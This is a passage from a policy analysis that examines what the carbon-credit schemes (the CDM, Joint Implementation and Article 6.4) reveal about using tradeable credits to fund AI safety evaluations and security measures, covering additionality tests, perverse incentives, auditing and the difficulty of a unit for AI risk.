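The legal test also covers indirect requirements. Suppose a government runs a support scheme to reach a fixed national total of 12 evaluations. If another laboratory would otherwise have done the centre's 8 extra evaluations, the centre cannot claim credit for them.

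For standardised products such as electricity, a performance test can replace the financial and practical tests. Projects pass if they beat a threshold, which must be strict enough that each passing project is at least 90% likely to be additional. Carbon Market Watch's *CMW recommendations on CMA further guidance to 6.4SBM* (2024) urged governments to make this option at least as strict as the financial test. AI evaluations differ too much from one another to qualify for this test.

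AI safety measures would easily pass the rule on locking in technology, since equipment that lasts ten years or less can be assumed to carry no such risk. But the rule could miss a real problem, because paying to monitor a dangerous model might persuade its developer to keep running it.

Even a project that would not have happened without credits can earn too many of them if its baseline is too high. Down To Earth's *130 civil society groups urge UN to suspend first carbon credits* (2026) reports that at least 130 groups asked the supervisors in October 2026 to suspend credits from a cookstove project in Myanmar, the first project to receive credits under Article 6.4. The groups cited an estimate that it had received seven times too many.

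### Why the wrong projects apply

Applicants know more about their plans than the regulator does. This leads to what economists call adverse selection, where the people most eager to accept an offer are often those the other side least wants to make it to.

Kerr and Millard-Ball compare a project's profit without credits with the payment on offer. Suppose the payment is 10. A project that would otherwise lose 6 needs the payment to go ahead, so it is additional. A project that would make a profit of 2 goes ahead anyway, and one that would lose 15 would not go ahead even with the payment. The owner of the profitable project can sell credits at any price that covers the paperwork, while the owner who would lose 6 needs at least 6. Buyers looking for the cheapest credits will therefore tend to find projects that would have gone ahead anyway.

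A test can remove some of these projects. Suppose 100 apply and 30 are additional. The test correctly passes 80% of the 30, which is 24, and wrongly passes 40% of the other 70, which is 28. Of the 52 accepted projects, only 24, or 46%, are additional. The test has also turned away 6 good ones. In general:

**additional share of accepted projects = as / (as + (1 − a)f)**

Here a is the share of applicants that are additional, s is the share of additional applicants that the test passes, and f is the share of other applicants that it wrongly passes. The additional share of accepted applicants depends on both the test and the mix of applicants. If the scheme becomes known for easy money and the number of applicants who need no payment doubles to 140, the same test accepts 24 additional applicants and 56 others, and the additional share falls to 30%.

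A stricter test might pass half of the good projects (15) and 10% of the others (7). The additional share would rise to 68%, but the other 15 good projects would get nothing. To reach the 90% that Article 6.4 requires of performance tests while still passing 24 good projects, the test would have to wrongly pass fewer than 4% of the others. An auditor seems unlikely to be that accurate about the laboratory's security upgrade.

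### Laws and company promises as baselines

The law is an imperfect baseline, even though an auditor can read it, because AI laws often leave a good deal to judgement. A vaguer legal duty lets a laboratory present more of its work as extra. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires an adequate level of cybersecurity, and it covers much of the industry because it applies to models sold in the EU wherever the developer is based. The laboratory could claim that its old security was adequate and that the whole €40 million upgrade was voluntary, while a regulator might think the upgrade was the minimum the Act required.

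New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. A developer covered by the act should not earn credits for writing the framework, but might still claim them for some of the measures the framework describes. Under Illinois's SB 315, an auditor would likewise have to separate what each provision requires from what a laboratory chooses to add. The same measure could also be compulsory in one country and earn credits in another. Payers would then give more to countries with weaker laws, which may be where they most need to buy safety, but this would also reward those countries for not legislating.

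Companies' published frameworks are a less reliable baseline. The legal test under Article 6.4 counts only binding requirements, so a voluntary promise would matter mainly as evidence of what the company intended. Suppose one company promised six security controls and another promised two, and both end up with eight. If promises set the baseline, the more cautious company earns two credits and the other earns six, so the cautious one would have earned more by promising less.

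To judge what companies would have done anyway, a payer could use their safety frameworks as they stood before the scheme was announced. This would stop companies from weakening the frameworks to qualify, but the frameworks would soon be out of date. If the payer ignored them, it would pay companies for measures they had already promised. Even without a promise, a company might have acted anyway, since the pauses of 2026 showed that laboratories sometimes take expensive safety measures without payment.

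### What developers would spend for commercial reasons

Developers have a commercial interest in some kinds of safety, because accidents drive customers away. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which a provider supplies AI to several competing firms for use in their products, such as travel agencies with a chatbot that might give customers bad legal advice. The provider and each firm can pay for more safety training. The firms bear the cost of accidents directly, while the provider benefits because firms will pay more for safer AI.

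Each firm adds safety training until a further unit would cost more than it saved. In the model, the resulting level is:

**k = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))**

Here λ is the cost of each unit of safety data, b measures how much a lack of such data adds to the firm's costs, A measures how strongly higher costs reduce its profit, and β measures how quickly accidents fall as the data grow. If a law requires the firms' products to meet a level below k, the firms already exceed it, so neither the law nor credits for meeting it would lead to any improvement.

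Even a payment that changes behaviour can be wasteful. Suppose β is 1, the provider contributes almost nothing, and a firm would buy 100 units of safety data without help. If a payer covers half the cost of every unit, the firm buys about 141. The payer has spent the full price of about 71 units to get 41 more, so each extra unit has cost it 1.7 times the full price. Paying the same subsidy only on units above 100 would get the same increase for less than a third of the money. But the payer would need to know the baseline, which depends on the firm's profits and accident costs.

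The model also includes a form of leakage, in which firms do less safety training when the provider does more. If the market level is 100 and the provider supplies the equivalent of 40, the firms add 60. If credits persuade the provider to supply 70, the firms add only 30 and the total stays at 100. The provider could show an auditor 30 additional units, but customers would be no safer. The total rises only once the provider alone supplies more than 100.

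However, Tsoy finds that providers may invest less than would be best for the industry because they do not receive the full benefit, so a subsidy might help. The model leaves out catastrophic risks and treats the firms as alike, so it cannot give a baseline for the measures that other countries would most want to buy. The commercial baseline is probably lower for a measure whose benefits go mostly to outsiders, such as testing a model for help with biological weapons. It is probably higher for the security upgrade, because a laboratory has a commercial reason to protect its weights.

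### The reward for delaying a law

If legally required measures earn no credits, a government that passes a safety law loses income. Suppose a country is considering a law that would require the centre's 8 extra evaluations. They cost €1.6 million a year and are worth €2 million a year to the country, so without a credit scheme it would pass the law and gain €400,000 a year. With the scheme, it can choose not to pass the law, do the same evaluations and sell the credits for €2.4 million a year. Its gain rises to €2.8 million a year, and the payers are buying evaluations that the law would have given them for free. Companies that earn credits would also have a reason to lobby for delaying the law.

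The CDM faced this problem in Costa Rica. Kerr and Millard-Ball describe a hydroelectric project there. The CDM first rejected the project's proposed method because a new national policy required private generators to use renewable energy. This implied that the project would have happened anyway, so Costa Rica lost credits for having adopted the policy. The Executive Board then ruled that baselines should ignore national policies adopted after 2001 that favoured low-emission technology. A companion rule excluded policies adopted after December 1997 that favoured high-emission technology, since a government could otherwise raise its baseline by encouraging pollution.

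The 2001 rule removed a penalty for good policy, but it also let projects earn credits for things that governments would have required anyway. Under the same rule, the country with the testing centre could pass the law and still sell 8 credits a year. The payers would still waste €2.4 million, but the country would at least have a law, which would bind later governments and might cover laboratories that never applied for credits.

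Article 6.4 has a different exception, which lets legally required measures qualify if the law refers to the mechanism or formally includes it as a way of carrying out the law. A poor country could therefore pass a testing law that relied on credits to pay for the tests. This makes sense if the government could not otherwise afford the tests, but another government might add a sentence about credits to a law it would have passed anyway.

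For AI, a payer could instead promise to fund the centre until a fixed date whether or not the law passes. The government would have nothing to gain by delaying the law. The payer would knowingly fund some evaluations that the law would have required anyway, and would have to accept that expense to get the law sooner.

### Ways to improve a weak test

The table applies several remedies to the 52 projects that passed the test, of which 24 are additional. It assumes that every project costs the same and that the normal payment covers the whole cost. The amounts that additional projects need are assumed to be spread evenly between almost nothing and the full cost. The result for the positive list is invented. "Lost" includes the 6 good projects that had already failed the test, and the last column is in multiples of one project's cost.

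| Remedy | Additional projects paid | Other projects paid | Additional projects lost | Payment per additional project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test alone | 24 | 28 | 6 | 2.2 |
| Positive list | 15 | 5 | 15 | 1.3 |
| Conservative baseline that cuts credits by a quarter | 18 | 28 | 12 | 1.9 |
| Discounted credits or co-payment, at half | 12 | 28 | 18 | 1.7 |
| Lottery for half the places | 12 | 14 | 18 | 2.2 |

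A positive list names types of project that qualify automatically, such as the first testing centre in a low-income country. It saves applicants the cost of a financial analysis and gives them less opportunity to exaggerate. UNFCCC's *Demonstration of additionality of small-scale project activities*, a draft CDM tool, would have replaced an exemption based on the size of each unit with a longer positive list. But good projects of types not on the list get nothing, and officials have to keep the list up to date. The suggested validity for some methods under Article 6.4 is about three years, which would be far too long for AI, where a security measure can go from unusual to routine much faster.

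A conservative baseline deliberately gives applicants less credit than the best estimate suggests. If the payer sets the testing centre's baseline at 6 instead of 4, the centre earns €1.8 million for extra work costing €1.6 million and still goes ahead. At a baseline of 7 it would earn only €1.5 million, so a centre that depended on credits would not open, while one that was going to open anyway would still take the money. Kerr and Millard-Ball argue that conservative baselines in the CDM reduce the number of unearned credits per project but can drive away the projects that needed the money.

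Down To Earth explains that Article 6.4 also lowers baselines over time, partly because countries' own climate policies should reduce emissions anyway. Several cautious rules can add up. For example, three separate cuts of 10% leave only 73% of the credits. A draft decision at the COP31 climate summit in November 2026 asked the supervisors to study whether such cuts had become excessive, according to UA.News' *COP31 draft decision calls for review of UN carbon market rules*. The EU, Switzerland and Senegal reportedly opposed weakening the standards.

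Under discounting, the regulator issues, say, one credit for every two results. In the example, this reduces credits from 52 to 20, while real results fall from 24 to 12. The surplus of credits over real results shrinks from 28 to 8, which matters if buyers use the credits as offsets. But only 30% of the paid projects are additional. If the regulator responds with a deeper discount, more of the additional projects leave. Kerr and Millard-Ball warn that in an extreme case this could continue until only projects that needed no payment were left.

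They also describe tightening the buyers' targets as a way to accept weak credits without turning projects away. If 28 credits out of 52 are worthless, the buyers' combined duty could rise by 28. This works only if someone can estimate the number of worthless credits, and in a small poll, CDM experts' estimates ranged from 0% to 100% of projects in a given sector.

Requiring applicants to pay part of the cost, known as co-payment, reduces what the funder loses on projects that would have happened anyway. But willingness to contribute is a poor sign that a project needed outside funding, since an applicant that values it highly may have been ready to pay for all of it. Co-payment is also hardest on poor countries, because a government with no budget for testing would have to withdraw, while a rich laboratory could easily pay its share of an upgrade.

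With randomised allocation, the payer draws lots among the projects that pass the test and compares the winners with the losers. If 26 of the 52 are paid and go ahead, about 14 of the unpaid 26 should go ahead too. The difference of 12 means that roughly 46% of the payments caused a project to go ahead, and nobody has to judge an applicant's private plans to work this out. With groups this small, however, chance could easily move the estimate to 30% or 60%. Losers might also postpone their projects to enter the next draw, which would make the payments look more effective than they were.

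A lottery would suit a programme that trained evaluators at many universities or helped many small agencies set up incident reporting. It would not suit the laboratory's security upgrade, because there are too few frontier laboratories for the comparison to prove much, and the payer would have to leave some of their model weights easier to steal.

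## What went wrong with the Clean Development Mechanism?

The CDM's Executive Board registered nearly 8,000 projects and issued more than two billion credits, which gave researchers plenty of evidence on how the scheme worked. The main evaluations found that a large share of the credits did not represent real reductions. Other projects did cut emissions but earned far more than the cuts cost, and some owners created more pollution to be paid for removing it. The causes of some of these failures, but not all, would also be present in a credit scheme for AI safety.

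### Projects that did not need the money

In an early study, Öko-Institut's *Is the CDM fulfilling its environmental and sustainable development objectives?* (2007), Lambert Schneider examined 93 randomly chosen registered projects. He judged additionality unlikely or questionable for about 40% of registered projects, which accounted for roughly 20% of expected credits.

The best-known evaluation, *How additional is the Clean Development Mechanism?* (Cames, Harthan and colleagues, 2016), came nine years later and was written for the European Commission. It assessed whole types of project, looking at how common the technology already was, whether the approved methods set reasonable baselines, and how much the credits added to a project's profit.

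A hypothetical wind farm shows how a project's other income affects whether it needs credits. The farm sells 110,000 megawatt-hours of electricity a year at €60 each, earning €6.6 million. If each megawatt-hour avoids 0.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide, the farm also earns 99,000 credits. At €3 each, they are worth about €300,000, less than 5% of its electricity income, and few investors would build or abandon a wind farm over so little. A landfill that burns its methane without generating electricity has no income except credits, so it is much more likely to need them.

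Cames and colleagues concluded that 85% of the projects they covered were unlikely to deliver reductions that were both additional and correctly counted. The same was true of 73% of the credits these projects could have produced between 2013 and 2020. Only 2% of projects and 7% of credits were highly likely to meet both conditions. Wind, hydropower and waste-heat recovery projects did badly, while projects that destroyed industrial gases or landfill methane did much better.

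The 85% is a judgement about types of project, so it does not show which individual wind farms depended on credits. It also depends on the credit price. At €20 a credit, the invented wind farm would earn almost €2 million a year more, which might well decide whether a bank would lend to it. Carbon Market Watch (2017), a campaign group that wanted the CDM to end, said that using the doubtful credits could add more than 3.5 billion tonnes to global emissions by 2020. The actual increase in those years was probably much smaller, because few buyers were left.

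A frontier laboratory would usually be like the wind farm. If its €40 million security upgrade earned €1 million in credits, the credits would rarely determine whether the laboratory made the upgrade. The testing centre is more like the landfill, because credits are its only income.

### Comparing projects with their neighbours

*Do carbon offsets offset carbon?* (Calel, Colmer and colleagues, 2025) uses data on more than 1,000 Indian wind farms to find pairs in which the farm with CDM credits appeared to be a better investment than a competitor without them. If one developer found a less windy site worth building on without credits, a windier site nearby was very likely worth building on without them too. This method avoids having to guess anyone's intentions.

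Researchers estimated that at least 52% of the approved credits went to projects that developers would very likely have built anyway. *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?*, the investment firm Mirova's summary of the research, gives the sample as 1,346 farms built between 1992 and 2013, of which 476 had registered with the CDM. By number of farms rather than credits, about 54% of those registered failed the comparison.

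The method gives a minimum, since a farm with no suitable neighbour might also have been built without help. But it would be wrong about a farm whose unsupported neighbour had a hidden advantage, such as cheap land or a buyer who paid more for its electricity. The result also covers only one technology in one country. It is still strong evidence against the CDM's test, because before the scheme began, people expected Indian wind farms to be among the projects where credits would make a difference. Calel and colleagues also estimated that selling these credits to polluters substantially raised global emissions.

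India had hundreds of wind farms without CDM support that could be compared with the supported ones. There are only a handful of frontier laboratories, so nobody could check a security upgrade this way, and bad credits would probably go unnoticed for longer. The method might work for chip registries or evaluator training if many countries adopted them and some did so without payment.

In China, credits sometimes went to factories that were about to grow. VoxChina's *Paying to Pollute* summarises a study of manufacturers that sold credits for using energy more efficiently. Their emissions rose by almost half over four years compared with those of similar firms that had not applied. Efficient factories have lower costs, which lets them sell more. The credits did not cause all of the growth, because firms that already plan to expand are also the most likely to buy new equipment. But regulators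 compared each factory with a less efficient version of itself and did not account for the possibility that it would otherwise have stayed smaller.

Some AI safety measures could have the same effect. If payments make a model more reliable, its developer may sell it to hospitals and banks that would not have used the old version. Each use would be safer, but there would be many more uses. This is less of a concern for measures that do not improve the product, such as protecting model weights from theft.

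### Estimates across several schemes

*Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst et al., 2024) is the broadest review. It combines 14 studies of 2,346 projects with evidence from 51 similar activities that had not sold credits. The projects came from the CDM, Joint Implementation (a related Kyoto scheme), voluntary markets and other programmes. They had produced credits for almost a billion tonnes, about a fifth of all credits issued.

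Each of the underlying studies estimated what would have happened without the project, for example by comparing protected forests with similar forests elsewhere or by measuring how much wood households burned with and without improved stoves. Probst and colleagues then divided the estimated real reductions by the number of credits issued.

| Type of project | Estimated real reductions per 100 credits |
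|---|---|
| Destruction of HFC-23 | 68 |
| Avoided deforestation | 25 |
| Destruction of sulphur hexafluoride (SF6) | 16 |
| Efficient cookstoves | 11 |
| Wind power | No statistically significant reduction |
| Improved forest management | No statistically significant reduction |
| All the projects reviewed | Fewer than 16 |

The total covers only the types of project that researchers had studied carefully. For example, it omits most landfill projects, which Cames and colleagues rated relatively well. Some rows are based on very few studies, and finding no significant reduction from wind power does not prove that credits never led to a new wind farm. The cookstove result suggests a problem that a better additionality test would not solve. A charity may hand out stoves only because of the credits, and still receive several times more credits than it should if people keep using their old stoves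 as well.

A credit for AI evaluations would have the same weakness if the rules assumed that developers acted on the results.

### When the waste is worth more than the product

HFC-23 projects score best in the table, yet they became the CDM's most notorious. The gas is a by-product of making HCFC-22, a refrigerant that is also a raw material for plastics such as Teflon. Most plants in developing countries used to release it into the air. It traps so much heat that the CDM counted one tonne as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

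Suppose a plant makes a tonne of HCFC-22 and sells it for €1,500. If the by-product, HFC-23, amounts to 3% of output, the plant also makes 30 kilograms of that. Burning the HFC-23 earns 0.03 × 11,700 = 351 credits, worth €3,510 at €10 each. If burning it costs €0.20 per credit, or about €70 in total, the plant earns more than twice as much from destroying the HFC-23 as from selling the HCFC-22.

In *Is the global carbon market working?* (2007), Michael Wara calculated that refrigerant manufacturers could earn almost twice as much from credits for destroying HFC-23 as from the refrigerant itself. He estimated that buyers would pay about €4.7 billion for these credits by 2012, while capturing and destroying the gas would probably cost less than €100 million. Most of the plants had no other reason to destroy the gas, and the climate benefited when they did, but nearly all the money went to owners,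 governments and traders rather than toward reducing emissions.

The Executive Board foresaw that companies might build new plants mainly to earn credits from their waste. The rules therefore admitted only plants with at least three years of operation between 2000 and 2004, and limited credits to each plant's past production. They also capped the share of by-product that could earn credits at 3%. These limits prevented a rush of new factories, but existing plants still gained by producing up to their limits.

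In *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (2011), Schneider used the plants' own monitoring reports to check whether they changed their output to earn more credits. Most of the 19 registered projects were in China and India. Some plants produced just enough refrigerant or by-product to earn the maximum number of credits. One plant generated less HFC-23 while it could not claim credits and more once it could. Another stopped production after reaching its yearly limit and restarted when the next crediting year began.

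The monitoring data cannot show exactly how much each plant would have produced without credits, since demand for refrigerant also changes from year to year. However, there is no obvious commercial reason to shut down a plant when it reaches a credit limit. Operators also partly control the by-product rate, because a well-run plant wastes less of its raw material.

The Board suspended new credits for some of these plants in 2010 while it investigated, and in 2011 it lowered the maximum by-product rate from 3% to 1%. At 1%, the plant in the example would earn 117 credits per tonne of refrigerant, still worth far more than the cost of destroying the gas. In January 2011, EU member states voted to ban HFC-23 credits from the EU carbon market, along with credits for destroying nitrous oxide at plants that make adipic acid, an ingredient of nylon. The ban took full effect in May 2013.

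The adipic acid credits caused leakage. During the economic downturn of 2008 and 2009, plants that earned credits kept production high while others cut back. Some production shifted to plants that were paid to destroy their nitrous oxide, and some of it came from plants that already did so without credits.

China taxed HFC-23 credits at 65%, so its government also profited while the gas remained legal. Governments later turned to regulation. In the 2016 Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, they agreed to destroy HFC-23 as far as practicable from 2020. *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions* (Stanley et al., 2020) measured the gas in the atmosphere and found that emissions in 2018, after the credits had ended, were the highest on record, although China and India had reported large cuts.

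The trouble arose because the payment was much higher than the cost and the recipient could create more of what it was paid to remove. An AI scheme could easily have the same problem. If a fund paid a developer €300,000 for every serious flaw it found and fixed, and each fix cost €20,000, the developer could be careless with early versions of a model and then collect the money for repairing them. Payments for withholding dangerous models would also give developers a reason to train them. The testing centre has less opportunity to create problems for profit because it does not build the models.

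### Russia and the surplus permits

Joint Implementation (JI) covered projects in countries that had their own Kyoto targets. In theory this made it safer than the CDM, because the selling country had to give up one of its own permits for every credit. If it approved a worthless project, it would have to make up the difference at home.

However, Russian and Ukrainian emissions had fallen steeply with the collapse of Soviet industry after 1990, so both countries had far more permits than they needed. Suppose a country may emit 100 tonnes and actually emits 70. If it sells 10 worthless credits, it gives up 10 permits but still has 20 more than it needs, while the buyer emits 10 tonnes more. Russia and Ukraine also approved most of their projects without international supervision.

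*Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects in Russia* (Schneider and Kollmuss, 2015) found that every HFC-23 and SF6 project in Russia under JI increased its waste gas to unprecedented levels after a rule change let the plants earn credits for the extra waste. SF6 is an insulating gas used in electrical equipment, and it traps even more heat than HFC-23.

Only a few plants took part, and Schneider and Kollmuss could not observe the managers' motives. But the timing suggests that the managers were responding to the credits, because production had not risen in this way while the projects could earn nothing from extra waste. The CDM's limits were imperfect, but the Russian plants showed that the results could be much worse without them.

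A companion study by Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015), *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?*, examined a random sample of 60 Joint Implementation (JI) projects. They found the claim of additionality implausible for about three-quarters of the credits, and estimated that JI may have raised global emissions by around 600 million tonnes. Like the estimate by Cames and colleagues, this one depends on their judgement of project documents. It also depends on extending the sample to the whole scheme.

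AI safety credits would have the same problem if a country could meet its own target too easily. In the earlier illustration, each host country must carry out 20 evaluations a year. If a host already does 30, it could sell credits for the other 10 without doing any more testing, and the buyer could then do 10 fewer. Negotiators might well set easy targets to persuade reluctant countries to sign.

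### Who checked the projects

CDM project owners chose and paid their own auditors, so an auditor that rejected many applications could expect fewer customers. The Board found faults in the procedures of some of the largest auditors and suspended them, including DNV in 2008, SGS in 2009 and TÜV SÜD in 2010. It later let them return.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that changing who pays auditors can help. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator. At a random group of factories, they assigned auditors by lot, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and had other people repeat some measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. Because the experiment changed several things at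 once, it doesn't show how much of the effect came from the payment rule.

An AI scheme could copy these rules, with a fund assigning evaluators to laboratories. This would be harder because there are so few qualified evaluators, and many of them have worked for the companies or may want to. Evaluators also need the laboratory's cooperation to see anything important, whereas an inspector with a gas meter can take a reading at a factory without needing an explanation of its chemistry.

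### Paperwork and unequal access

Large and small CDM projects needed much the same paperwork. If this cost €200,000 over the life of a project, a chemical plant that earned a million credits would pay €0.20 a credit, while a group of villages that earned 20,000 would pay €10 a credit, which may be the entire sale price. The CDM introduced simpler rules for small projects and let organisers combine many of them in one programme, but large industrial projects kept a considerable advantage.

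China and India hosted about 70% of registered projects, while all of Africa hosted only about 3%. This was partly because China and India had more factories and power stations to improve. They also had officials who could approve applications, consultants who knew the rules, and banks willing to lend. From 2013, the EU accepted credits from newly registered projects only if the projects were in the least developed countries, but by then credits were worth so little that the rule did not help these countries much.

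Safety credits would probably go to countries that already have computer scientists and a working testing institute. If the need is greatest in the countries with the least oversight, the money would not reach them. High fixed costs would matter less to a frontier laboratory, which could easily afford an application.

Running the central body also costs money. According to UNFCCC's *Draft annual report of the Supervisory Body* (2026), the supervisors of the Article 6.4 mechanism spent $8.4 million in the first half of 2026 and received $352,000. They expected to spend $16.5 million over the year, all from existing funds, and projected a $4.7 million shortfall by the end of 2027, before counting new income.

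An AI scheme with costs of that size and a 5% fee on sales would have to handle $330 million of credits a year to pay for itself. The testing centre sells €2.4 million of credits a year, so the scheme would need well over a hundred such centres. Most of the Article 6.4 budget goes on staff and outside contractors, and the AI scheme would need specialists who could earn much more at an AI laboratory.

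### The price collapse

The price of a CDM credit fell from more than €20 in 2008 to less than €1 by the end of 2012. Companies in the EU carbon market had been by far the largest buyers, but the EU limited how many credits they could use up to 2020. A recession reduced their emissions, and so their need for credits, while the Board continued to issue new ones.

A limit of this kind means prices can easily collapse. If buyers may use 1,000 credits and sellers offer 1,500, the sellers compete until the price barely covers the cost of issuing a credit. The CDM's surplus credits had few other buyers, because the United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, Canada left it, and Japan and Russia refused new targets for the period after 2012. The EU then decided to meet its 2030 target without international credits.

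NewClimate Institute (2015), a research organisation, drew on a survey of 1,310 projects and found that some owners kept their equipment running but stopped applying for credits, because the credits were no longer worth the expense. This was better for the climate, since these reductions no longer entitled anyone to emit more elsewhere. But a project that needs income from credits to cover its running costs may have to shut down.

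The market collapsed because almost all demand came from one group of governments, which could change its rules. AI safety credits might depend on even fewer buyers. If the only host country that bought credits reduced its duty from 20 evaluations to 12, it could do all 12 itself and buy none. The testing centre would still have to pay salaries, and dismissing trained evaluators would waste much of what the earlier payments had bought.

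### What can be said for the CDM

In a letter replying to Cames and colleagues, the International Emissions Trading Association (IETA, 2017) argued that the CDM's benefits had far outweighed its shortcomings and that the scheme had steadily improved with experience. IETA represents businesses with an interest in carbon trading, but there is evidence for some of its claims.

The CDM did find cheap reductions. The CDM Policy Dialogue, a review panel set up by the Executive Board, estimated in 2012 that the scheme had saved rich countries at least $3.6 billion. Some of this saving is illusory, since a credit that represents no real reduction is also cheaper than cutting emissions at home. But destroying HFC-23 did cut emissions cheaply, even though buyers paid too much for the credits. The CDM also showed how little the destruction cost, which made it easier for governments to ask for it later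 without offering credits.

The CDM also created expertise. Officials in more than a hundred countries learned to assess projects, and engineers wrote over 200 methods for measuring emissions. The first method adopted for the Article 6.4 mechanism covers the burning and use of landfill gas, according to Mayer Brown's *COP30 Approves Key Decisions On Paris Agreement Market Mechanisms* (2025). Landfill gas projects did relatively well in the evaluation by Cames and colleagues. An AI scheme might likewise leave behind trained evaluators and better tests even if its credits failed, though a training grant could do the same without credits.

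Researchers also disagree about how to tell that a project was not additional. Kuriyama and Koakutsu (2016), in *Quantitative Assessment of Certified Emission Reductions from Non-additional CDM projects*, took account of whether projects made financial sense at the low credit prices after 2013. But being profitable when credits are worth almost nothing does not prove that a project would have been built without them, because developers decide whether to build using the price they expect at the time. A developer that has already spent €60 million on a wind farm will keep it running at any credit price if it costs €1.5 million a year to run and earns €6.6 million a year from electricity. The same developer might not have built the farm in 2007 without expecting income from credits.

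The inference is safer for a project that has running costs and no other income. If a landfill keeps burning methane after credits become worthless, its owner must have another reason, such as a law or a grant. The same distinction would apply to AI. If a laboratory keeps paying for expensive monitoring after the payments stop, it probably had its own reasons to do so. Keeping new locks is very little evidence of such reasons, because locks cost little to keep once installed.

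These disputes weaken any single percentage more than the general conclusion. The evaluations used documents, finances, comparisons between neighbours and physical measurements, and all of them found serious over-crediting in large parts of the schemes. Carbon Mechanisms pointed out that the Paris Agreement does not just continue the CDM with slight changes, so the new mechanism need not repeat every mistake. Öko-Institut, which led the 2016 evaluation, is less hopeful because it regards many of the shortcomings as inherent in crediting, especially the uncertainty about additionality and the fact that developers have more information than regulators.

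### The first credits under the Paris Agreement

The CDM is now closing. Mayer Brown reports that governments gave its projects until 30 June 2026 to apply to move to the Article 6.4 mechanism, and transferred $26.8 million from the CDM's trust fund to the new mechanism. By February 2026, more than 165 projects had their host countries' approval to move (S&P Global 2026, in Chinese). Jain (2026, *Host country approvals narrow PACM pipeline*) reported that the need for this approval, a backlog of projects and the slow arrival of new methods were limiting supply.

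The Myanmar cookstove project won approval on 26 February 2026 for the first credits under the new mechanism. The credits cover 58,428 tonnes over 17 months, according to S&P Global. The supervisors used newer data and more cautious calculations, which resulted in about 40% fewer credits than under the CDM. Ekonomim (2026), a Turkish newspaper, reports that some of the credits can go to South Korea's carbon market, while Myanmar keeps the rest for its own climate target.

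The project soon attracted complaints. Down To Earth's *First UN carbon credits under Paris Agreement face scrutiny* (2026) describes a report in which three civil society groups objected that the project's main government partner was a ministry under military control. They also said auditors had relied on remote interviews because it was too dangerous to visit. An earlier analysis had found that the project might have received more than 14 times too many credits under the CDM, an error too large for a 40% cut to correct.

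Global Forest Coalition's *Civil society groups call for suspension of first-ever Article 6.4 carbon credits* (2026) also calls for an independent investigation. The critics oppose the project and their estimates are not court findings, but any audit without site visits has a serious weakness. A similar problem could arise in AI if a laboratory refused auditors access for security reasons, because even a cautious formula would be little use if auditors could not check its inputs.

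In October 2026 the supervisors tightened one rule, requiring cookstove projects to put some credits into a reserve in case people later cut down or burned the forests the projects claim to protect. UA.News reports that they refused a request for an exemption that developers, corporate buyers, some environmental groups and the UN Environment Programme had supported. At COP31 in November, large developing countries, including India and China, and some of the poorest countries were among those pressing for a review of the mechanism's cautious rules.

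COP31 ended on 22 November without a general political agreement. At least 32 countries rejected the proposed text in the closing session, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). Governments did adopt guidance on carbon markets under Article 6, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*, which doesn't describe the guidance's terms.

Demand may return, mainly from Europe again. *Article 6 Of The Paris Agreement Decoded* (Sarac, 2026) describes a provisional EU agreement to cut emissions by 90% by 2040. International credits could cover up to five percentage points of that cut, measured against 1990 emissions, so the EU could cut its own emissions by 85% and buy the rest. Buying the full five points would take more than 200 million tonnes of credits a year, thousands of times the size of the first issue of credits. The United States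 has announced that it intends to leave the UN climate convention.

The EU does not plan to use these credits fully until 2036, which gives regulators time to improve the rules before most of the money arrives. The delay also means that anyone who builds a project now is relying on a promise that European governments could change, as they did after 2012.

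## Can AI risk be counted like emissions?

Auditors of the CDM argued over how many tonnes of emissions a project had avoided, but not over whether a tonne in India was equivalent to a tonne in Germany. Credits for AI safety would need a unit that buyers and sellers could exchange just as freely. Nobody has a unit of AI risk, so the proposed trading schemes for AI count computing, or the electricity it uses, instead.

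### Why tonnes of carbon dioxide are interchangeable

Carbon dioxide stays in the air long enough to spread around the world, so a tonne from one country warms the planet about as much as a tonne from another. *Summary for Policymakers* (Allan, Arias and colleagues, 2021), part of an assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), describes such gases as "well-mixed" and reports a near-linear relationship between total emissions of carbon dioxide and the rise in global temperature. Tonnes therefore add up, so ten factories that each emit 100 tonnes have the same effect as one that emits 1,000.

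The IPCC estimates that every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon emitted likely causes 1.0 to 2.3°C of warming, or roughly 0.3 to 0.6°C for the same weight of carbon dioxide. Emissions can be traded despite this uncertainty because traders only need to know that each tonne does as much harm as the next. If one factory emits a tonne less and another a tonne more, the temperature ends up the same whichever figure is right.

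Emissions are also easy to calculate. A tonne of carbon produces about 3.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide when it burns, so a tonne of coal that is 70% carbon produces about 2.6 tonnes. An auditor can calculate emissions from fuel receipts without putting a sensor in the chimney.

For limiting warming, tonnes of carbon dioxide are about as interchangeable as any pollution gets, but they differ in their other effects. The Center for Progressive Reform points out that burning fuel also releases pollutants that harm people living nearby, and that old, dirty plants are more likely to buy allowances than to clean up. Other greenhouse gases need an exchange rate with carbon dioxide, like the one that made destroying HFC-23 so profitable.

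### Why units of AI risk are not

The harm a model might do depends heavily on where it is and who can use it. The same model is more dangerous on a public download site than in a guarded data centre, and more dangerous when connected to a power grid than to a chess website.

Risks from separate models don't just add up either, because abilities can appear suddenly as models grow. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Early versions could do almost no arithmetic, and then scores jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP of training. Some researchers think such jumps come from how people score the tests, but many dangers depend on whether a model succeeds or fails at a task. Suppose the ability to design a dangerous virus appears only above 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Ten models trained with 10^25 FLOP each would not have it, but one trained with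 10^26 FLOP would, even though the total compute is the same.

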